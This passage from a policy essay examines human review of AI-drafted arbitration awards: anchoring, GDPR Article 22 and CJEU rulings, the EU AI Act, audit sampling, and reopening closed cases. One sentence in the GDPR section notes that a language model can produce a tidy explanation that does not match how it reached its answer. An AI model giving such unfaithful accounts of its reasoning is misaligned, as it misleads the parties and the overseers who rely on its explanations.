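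A small change to the process could also reduce anchoring. The arbitrator already reviews and edits a list of the issues before the AI analyses them. At that point, the arbitrator could give a provisional answer on each issue, such as whether a clause makes the owner's payment a condition of the debt. The arbitrator would then have taken a position before reading the AI's analysis, and the platform could record every disagreement. This would take perhaps half an hour in a simple case. It is a weaker check than a fresh decision on the whole file, because the AI has still chosen which issues to list and how to word them.

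### The parties as reviewers

The AAA can fairly answer that the arbitrator isn't the only person checking. Both parties correct the system's summaries, and they know the facts better than the arbitrator and have money at stake. They would catch a missed invoice, a wrong date or an argument attributed to the wrong side. Their check might have helped the condominium owner in British Columbia whose first response the tribunal read as an admission, because the owner would have immediately corrected a summary that said they had admitted making all the alterations.

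The parties check the account of their own submissions, but the misreading of the clause appears only later, in the analysis and draft that they never see. An approved summary may even make the arbitrator more comfortable with the draft, because both sides have signed off on the earlier step.

The AAA could show both sides the legal analysis and give them a few days to respond. Some California judges do something similar by posting a tentative ruling before the hearing. The party about to lose would object in nearly every case, which would take time, and the arbitrator would have to separate sound objections from weak ones. But the subcontractor would at least learn that the case depended on the clause while the arbitrator could still change the result.

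### The European right to human intervention

European law gives people a more formal right to human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them to a similar degree. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

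So a phone company's subscriber who explicitly agreed to a fully automated ruling could still ask for a person afterwards. That is hard to reconcile with arbitration, in which consent is supposed to make the result final. But the organisation responsible for the decision provides the human intervention, and the article doesn't require the reviewer to start afresh. Guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities call for a thorough assessment by someone with the authority to change the outcome, which amounts to reconsideration on request. The right also belongs only to individuals, so a self-employed plasterer may have it but an incorporated subcontractor does not.

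Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) have made Article 22 stronger than it looks. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, a lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would escape Article 22, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

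The AI Arbitrator's "preliminary decision" looks vulnerable to the same reasoning. If arbitrators almost always signed what the system drafted, an individual could argue that the draft was the real decision and that Article 22 applied despite the signature. The AAA would answer that a bank receives only a number, while the arbitrator has the whole file and full power to rewrite the draft. The judgment also concerned predicting a person's behaviour, which is different from reading a contract. It isn't clear who would win, but how often arbitrators override the draft would be central evidence, so providers would have a legal reason to record it.

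The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what a person needs to contest a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The credit firm told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and what it disclosed suggested that her credit was good. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form she could understand. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a firm claiming a trade secret must put the disputed information before an authority or a court, which weighs the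 interests on both sides.

An explanation of that kind could expose the payment-clause error. A construction lawyer who read "You would have won if the contract had not mentioned the owner's payment" would see the problem at once. But the right is to learn how the system used personal data, and the wording of a building contract mostly isn't personal data. A language model can also write a tidy explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer, whereas the judgment requires an explanation of the principles actually applied.

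Article 22 may change because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the new text would no longer treat automated decisions as prohibited outside limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks among the EU institutions come next, so the existing article still applies (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

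### The AI Act and consumer disputes

The EU's AI Act regulates both AI systems and the people who run them. It classes AI as "high-risk" when a judicial authority uses it to help interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, or when a dispute resolution body uses it in a similar way and the outcome has legal effects. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that list arbitration among the processes covered. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a system can be high-risk even if it only assists and never recommends a result. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, 2026).

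High-risk systems must meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. The article on oversight requires providers to design the system so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. This is sensible, though the experiments suggest that awareness alone won't achieve much.

In the European Commission's examples, a system that drafts judgments is high-risk, with no exemption available, because it works so close to the decision. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual points the judge may have missed can be exempt, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers. The law is therefore less strict about tools that check a person's work than about tools whose work a person checks, and the evidence on anchoring supports that preference. A tool that warned an arbitrator that most courts read the payment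 clause differently would probably be high-risk because it would be interpreting the law, even though the subcontractor could benefit from that warning.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Arbitration institutions also dispute who should bear them. The draft guidelines treat the institutions as dispute resolution bodies, although tribunals normally make the decisions. In Wolters Kluwer's *Joint Cross-Institutional Initiative on the Draft EU Guidelines*, several institutions ask the Commission to apply the high-risk label to AI that a tribunal uses in deciding, and to exempt their administrative tools. That wouldn't help a provider like the AAA, whose system drafts the award. It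 is also unclear when the Act applies to arbitrations outside Europe. It covers systems whose output people use in the EU, but nobody yet knows whether enforcing an award against property in France counts as such use.

For consumers, the most specific rule is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025), which turns the Commission's 2023 proposal on reviewing automated procedures into law. An approved dispute body that uses automated means in deciding must tell the parties so, clearly and in advance, and tell them that they can ask for a person to review the outcome. The reviewer must be expert, independent and impartial. Member states have until 20 March 2028 to pass legislation and must apply it from 20 September 2028.

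Under the Directive, a consumer could ask for review even after a person had approved the AI's draft, because the recitals define the decision-making process as anything that influences whether the body takes the case or how it ends. But the reviewer comes from the same body, and the text doesn't require them to decide the case again from scratch or prevent the person who signed the draft from reviewing it. Both parties can ask for review, but a phone company with a legal department will find this easier than a subscriber who won €60, unless national law makes the request very simple. The subcontractor is again left out, although the Directive notes that member states can open such procedures to very small businesses.

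### A right to contest, or a right to a human?

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that the United States should adopt an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. They classify such rights by whether they set detailed procedures or a general standard, and by whether they guarantee only a process or also define what counts as a wrong decision. The GDPR's right to contest is general and mostly procedural. By contrast, the US statute on credit card disputes gives cardholders 60 days to write to the lender, requires the lender to resolve the dispute within 90 days, and lists the billing errors that count.

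The credit card model would suit AI adjudication better, because it would entitle the subcontractor to a correction whenever an award departs from the settled meaning of a contract term. If the subcontractor could only "contest" an award, the reviewer could read the draft, find it reasonable and confirm it.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that people should have a general right to a human decider. Huq considers several grounds for one, including accuracy and a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and finds that none supports a general right. Human deciders also make mistakes, and their reasoning can be just as hard to inspect. Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system whose predictions match what happens.

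The South Dakota cases support Huq on accuracy, because judges there made the same mistake as GPT-4o. A litigant who insisted on a human judge would often have got the same wrong answer and waited longer for it. The case for a human decision-maker is stronger when the parties chose one, as they had in *ARIHQ*, because they are entitled to what they agreed to whether or not it is more accurate. Two firms that chose an AI system have no such claim, and Huq's alternative seems the more useful right for them.

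It would need some adjustment for contract disputes. Errors can cluster on one clause, so the subcontractor would need a right to a system that performs well on payment disputes with this wording. To show that the system didn't perform well on them, the subcontractor would need the results of many other subcontractors' cases.

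## Auditing decisions and reopening closed cases

The provider of an AI adjudicator already holds the results that a losing subcontractor would need, because every case runs on its platform. It can use them for an audit, in which the reviewer chooses which decisions to check, whether or not a party complained. Shavell argued for appeals because losing parties lead the reviewer to mistakes. Parties who don't suspect a mistake can't do that, so someone else has to decide which files to open.

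### How many decisions to check

The simplest method is to pick files at random. Suppose that a share p of a provider's decisions contain a particular fault. A randomly chosen decision is free of the fault with probability 1 − p. If an auditor picks n decisions from a large pool, the chance that all of them are free of it is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. So:

chance that the sample includes at least one faulty decision = 1 − (1 − p)^n

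In the invented caseload of 10,000, the payment-clause error produced 600 wrong awards, so the error rate p is 6%. A sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of catching a fault requires checking about 3/p files, which is about 300 for a fault in 1% of decisions and about 3,000 for a fault in one decision in a thousand.

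The formula applies whether or not any party has noticed the fault. Caseload size hardly matters either, so auditing 50 files would work about as well for a million decisions as for 10,000.

A random sample also shows the provider which errors are common. The 50 files would contain about five wrong awards, and about three of those would be over the payment clause, which accounts for 60% of all wrong awards. The clause accounted for only 27% of the appeals that wronged parties brought.

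If a lawyer spends five hours on each file at $500 an hour, the audit costs $125,000. Repeating it for every 1,000 cases would add $125 to each case, or 5% of the $2,500 that the American Arbitration Association (AAA) charges. An audit of the first 1,000 decisions would probably find the error after 60 wrong awards instead of 600. Avoiding the other 540 would be worth $9.7 million to the subcontractors.

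### Recognising the fault

That estimate assumes the auditor can recognize a wrong award. An auditor who misreads the clause the same way the system did will approve all three wrong awards, and a sample of 500 would not solve the problem. An auditor is more likely to catch the error if they know the trade and decide the case from the file before seeing the award.

Even a good auditor may mistake a single wrong award for a random slip, and a sample of 50 has a 19% chance of containing fewer than two of the payment-clause errors. A rarer misread clause is harder to catch. If it appears in only 60 of the 10,000 cases, there is about a 26% chance that 50 random files include at least one of them.

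An auditor can catch many repeated errors by sorting the files by type of clause before sampling them. If there are 40 types and the auditor reads five cases of each, the 200 files will include five with the misread clause, all showing the same error. The provider can also count how often each kind of party wins under each clause, without anyone reading a contract. If subcontractors never win a particular kind of claim, that is worth checking, although the claim may simply be weak.

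The auditor can also write test disputes with known answers. For example, two contracts could differ only in that one has the payment clause from the running example and the other makes the owner's payment an express condition of the debt. In a state whose courts have settled both points, a system that dismisses both claims has the fault. Grimmelmann and colleagues' worry that legal meaning has no accessible ground truth matters less where courts have already ruled. The provider can run these tests before the system decides any real case and again whenever it changes the model. It still needs to sample real files, because the tests cover only the clauses that somebody thought of.

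### An audit that changed nothing

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides veterans' appeals over their benefits, mostly for disabilities. For nearly 15 years it randomly selected between 5% and 10% of its judges' draft opinions for "quality review". Full-time staff attorneys read these drafts, and when they found a legal error they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the veteran received it.

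Random selection made this a natural experiment, because the drafts that the team read differed from the rest only by chance. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the outcomes of the two groups, using nearly 600,000 cases. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the higher court reversed the decision. One of the researchers, David Ames, had once headed the review office.

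Meanwhile, the Board told Congress and the public that its decisions were 91% to 95% accurate. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the review team had passed as free of error. This is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because veterans are more likely to appeal decisions that look wrong, and the court often faults the explanation without saying that the veteran should have won. The randomised comparison doesn't have this problem.

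The accuracy figures were high because the Board counted errors very leniently. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) that the Board had earlier stopped counting mistakes that couldn't lead to a reversal or a remand (an order to decide the case again). Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the review was probably ineffective by design. Every error the team recorded lowered the accuracy figure, and the Board's performance figures affected its funding. The team also flagged only six drafts in a hundred, too few to make much difference when the court sent back most of the cases that reached it.

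Ho and Marcus write in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the quality review program at the Board of Veterans' Appeals gave the Board no incentive to improve. The same team studied quality assurance at three federal agencies in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* and found deep ambiguity about its purpose.

The Board's later audit had similar trouble. Elizabeth Curda (2023), testifying to Congress for GAO in *VA Disability Benefits*, said that in fiscal year 2022 the Board's reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under its newer appeals process. The accuracy rate was 91.9%, with a margin of about 1.5 percentage points. The sampling was sound, but the reviewers could count only "undebatable" errors, and the chief and most of the team had to agree on each one. Over three years, the court sent back at least part of about 80% of the Board decisions that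 veterans appealed. The Board had lost the raw data for two of the four years GAO examined, and it didn't check whether judges acted on the reviewers' memos. By 2025, according to GAO, it had a written procedure and was tracking the judges' responses.

The Board also rejected GAO's recommendation to study whether its judges were consistent, including whether many of them misunderstood the law in the same way. An AI provider would need that kind of study to find a systematic error. The payment-clause error would not have counted as "undebatable" either, since courts disagree about such clauses. A provider could therefore sample honestly for years, publish an accuracy rate of 94% and never record that error. A better audit would count every case in which a new decider reaches a different result, and the auditor's pay would not depend on the score.

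### The divorce form

Couples divorcing in England and Wales disclose their finances on Form E. The courts service offered an online version that calculated the totals, but some versions failed to subtract certain debts, so people looked richer than they were. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that Nicola Matheson-Durrant, a lay adviser to people without lawyers, found the error. According to The Independent, she had noticed that a client's figures were wrong.

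The Ministry of Justice heard about the fault on 10 December 2015 and put a corrected form online four days later without telling the public. Shailesh Vara, a minister, learned of it on 16 December and ordered an investigation. The courts service published a notice, *Divorce form information* (HMCTS, 2015), the next day. Vara reported the results of the investigation to parliament in January in *Family Justice* (Vara, 2016). The faulty versions had been online from April 2011 to January 2012 and again from April 2014. Staff checked all 36,527 cases with a Form E from those periods and found the wrong total in 3,638.

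Of these, 1,403 were still open, so the service could warn the courts before a judge made a final order. The other 2,235 were closed. Vara had the service write to everyone involved in them, explaining the fault and apologising. The letter said that people could do nothing or could ask the court to vary or set aside the order. It linked to guidance and a new form for applying, which was free.

Waiting for complaints would have found very few of these cases. By 21 January, 51 people had emailed the service's advertised address. The closed cases involved about 4,470 people, so even if every email came from one of them, only about 1% had written. An audit would have been much quicker. The fault affected 10% of the cases, so someone who redid the sums on 50 randomly chosen forms would have had a better than 99% chance of finding it.

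The service could list the affected cases because it knew when each faulty version was online and could redo the addition to check a total. It later did the same for Form E1, which parents use for some financial applications about children. Family Law's *Errors in old Form E1 version* reports that staff searched 459 cases and found three with the same mistake.

Undoing the outcomes was harder. A wrong total on one form didn't necessarily change a settlement, because the parties often dispute or replace the figures later. The divorce lawyer Julian Lipson told reporters that a settlement is normally undone only if one side deliberately hid or misrepresented something, and neither side had done so here. A solicitor in the Law Gazette pointed out that people would still need specialist advice, even without a court fee.

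The courts service searched less thoroughly for cases affected by a later fault in its case-management software. The fault could hide documents from view, including evidence in appeals over welfare benefits. According to the BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing*, staff first identified 609 suspect cases from the latest three months, though the fault was probably several years old. They examined 109, found one with a potentially significant effect, and stopped. Managers didn't tell judges or lawyers because they thought it would do more harm than good. An employee's whistleblowing complaint led to a second investigation.

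The service has since widened its checks to about 700,000 cases. *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal* (Sackman, 2025), a minister's answer to parliament, reports that in one of a first sample of 455 potentially affected cases, a missing document could have changed the result. The service offered the parties a new hearing. The managers may have been right that the fault rarely mattered, but they hadn't looked at enough cases to know, and one case in 455 is also compatible with a true rate of 1%.

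### What reopening requires

To reopen an AI system's decisions, the provider has to know which version of the system made each one. That means knowing the model, its instructions and the texts it could search, since a change in any of them could introduce or remove an error. The provider also needs the parties' submissions, the system's analysis, the draft and the arbitrator's edits. It can't count on recreating the analysis or draft later, because the same model can give different answers to the same question and its maker may have withdrawn it. The edits would also help show whether the arbitrator did more than sign the draft.

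The next step is to list the affected cases. A search for one exact sentence would miss contracts that word the clause differently, so the provider should search broadly and have a person read the results. Suppose a search of the 10,000 files returns 900 contracts that link payment to the owner's payment, and a lawyer spends 20 minutes on each. At $500 an hour, finding the 600 wrong awards would cost $150,000.

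The provider then has to tell both sides of each case. The Form E letter is a good model. A subcontractor also needs to know which sentence the system misread and that its own award relied on it. Without that information, it can't judge its chances any better than before.

The time limit for asking should start with this notice, because if it starts with the award, most of the time will have run out before anyone finds the fault. There should also be an outer limit, perhaps three years, so that firms can eventually close their books.

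Finally, the rules must set out what happens to the money. The 600 awards all dismissed claims, so nobody has to return a payment, but each contractor kept $18,000 that it owed. A fair rule would add interest, which comes to $4,320 over three years at 8% a year. The opposite error is harder to undo, because a subcontractor that wrongly won $18,000 may have spent it on wages, and an order to repay it at once could close the business. The provider could cover such cases from a fund. Covering all 600 awards would cost $10.8 million, or $1,080 for each of the 10,000 cases, but covering only the tenth in which the losing side couldn't pay would cost about $108 per case.

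### Applying this to the 600 awards

The AAA's present rules would block most of this. They allow only clerical corrections, within ten business days, and an arbitrator's authority generally ends with the final award unless the parties agree otherwise. The AAA could add a right to reopen, but the rules in force on the filing date govern each case, so the new right wouldn't cover the 600 awards. The contractors would have to agree to reopen them, and few would risk $18,000 by doing so.

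Telling the contractors could even make matters worse. If the awards were spread evenly over three years, the latest 200 would still be within the FAA's one-year limit for confirming an award. As soon as the letter arrived, the contractors in those cases could ask a court to turn the dismissals into judgments, and only the subcontractors in the latest 50 cases could still object. Any rule on reopening would therefore have to make both sides promise in advance not to do this.

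Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle for the provider than for everyone else, because the provider can write to a subcontractor about that subcontractor's case without revealing anything to an outsider. But nobody else can see the pattern, so the 600 subcontractors would learn of the error only if the provider looked for it and chose to tell them. Under the rules, the provider isn't liable if it doesn't.

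An AI provider could avoid these problems by writing the right to reopen into the original agreement. The parties would accept the award as final unless the provider finds that a fault in the system probably changed the result. In that case, either side could ask for a human decision within 60 days of being notified. *Hall Street* shouldn't prevent this, since it doesn't prevent private appeals.

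### The case against reopening

Courts don't usually reopen closed cases themselves. When British Columbia's Court of Appeal rejected the test that tribunal members had used for patio furniture, earlier losses under that test stood. If every new reading of the law reopened old cases, no judgment would be final. That is a serious objection, but the people who lost under the old test could have gone to court at the time, whereas the AAA's rules give the subcontractor no appeal on the merits. A right to reopen could also be limited to decisions that were wrong when the system made them, so a change in the law or a different answer from a newer model wouldn't be enough.

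Reopening the cases also costs more than finding them. The provider can't simply reverse the 600 dismissals, because the system dismissed each claim on the clause and may never have considered the contractor's other defences, such as bad workmanship. If each case takes an arbitrator five hours, the new decisions cost $1.5 million. Adding the search brings the total to $1.65 million, or 15% of the $10.8 million at stake. Rehearing would make no sense for phone subscribers overcharged $30 each, and the phone company should just credit their bills.

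The usual argument for finality, that both sides benefit from a quick end to the dispute, also has some force here. A contractor may have closed the project's accounts two years ago and bid for new work on the assumption that it owed nothing. Interest would make reopening the case even harder on the contractor, and a court might reasonably decline to award it if the contractor knew nothing of the fault.

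One objection to a duty to reopen cases is that it could lead providers to audit less, or to count only indisputable errors. A provider that finds the error faces a bill of $1.65 million and 600 angry contractors, while one that never looks pays nothing. The provider would therefore need a separate duty to audit, with an outsider drawing the sample and publishing the result. Otherwise, the right to reopen might leave subcontractors worse off.

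### What the AAA publishes

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says its AI Governance Committee oversees its use of the technology. In September it announced a new group of arbitrators and mediators to address emerging AI issues in dispute resolution (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The AAA's release notes are more useful to anyone hoping to reopen a case, because they are dated and numbered and disclose specific faults. The July notes mention the filing form that defaulted to a binding award and several faults closer to the decision itself.

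| What reopening requires | What the AAA has published |
|---|---|
| The system version behind each award | Release numbers for the platform, but no model version |
| A list of affected cases | Descriptions of faults, but no case numbers |
| Notice to the parties | Public notes, and an offer of help to users who run into certain faults |
| A time limit that starts with the notice | Ten business days from the award, for clerical errors only |
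| A rule for money already paid | None |

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) may well keep better records privately. It would need them to investigate one of the faults it fixed in July, which it describes as letting the award stage use the analysis of an issue before that analysis was complete. Another fault fixed that month let arbitrators move on to the amounts before giving the required feedback on the key issues. A third, still unfixed at the time, could make the case page wrongly indicate that the claimant had submitted no position statement. The AAA asked anyone who saw this to get in touch so it could confirm that the arbitrator had everything.

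None of this proves that any award was wrong, since a human arbitrator was supposed to review each one and some of the faults may have appeared only in testing. If the platform had issued only a few dozen awards by July, an arbitrator could reread all of them in a few weeks to check, and the AAA could write to the parties in any case where the unfinished analysis had affected the award.
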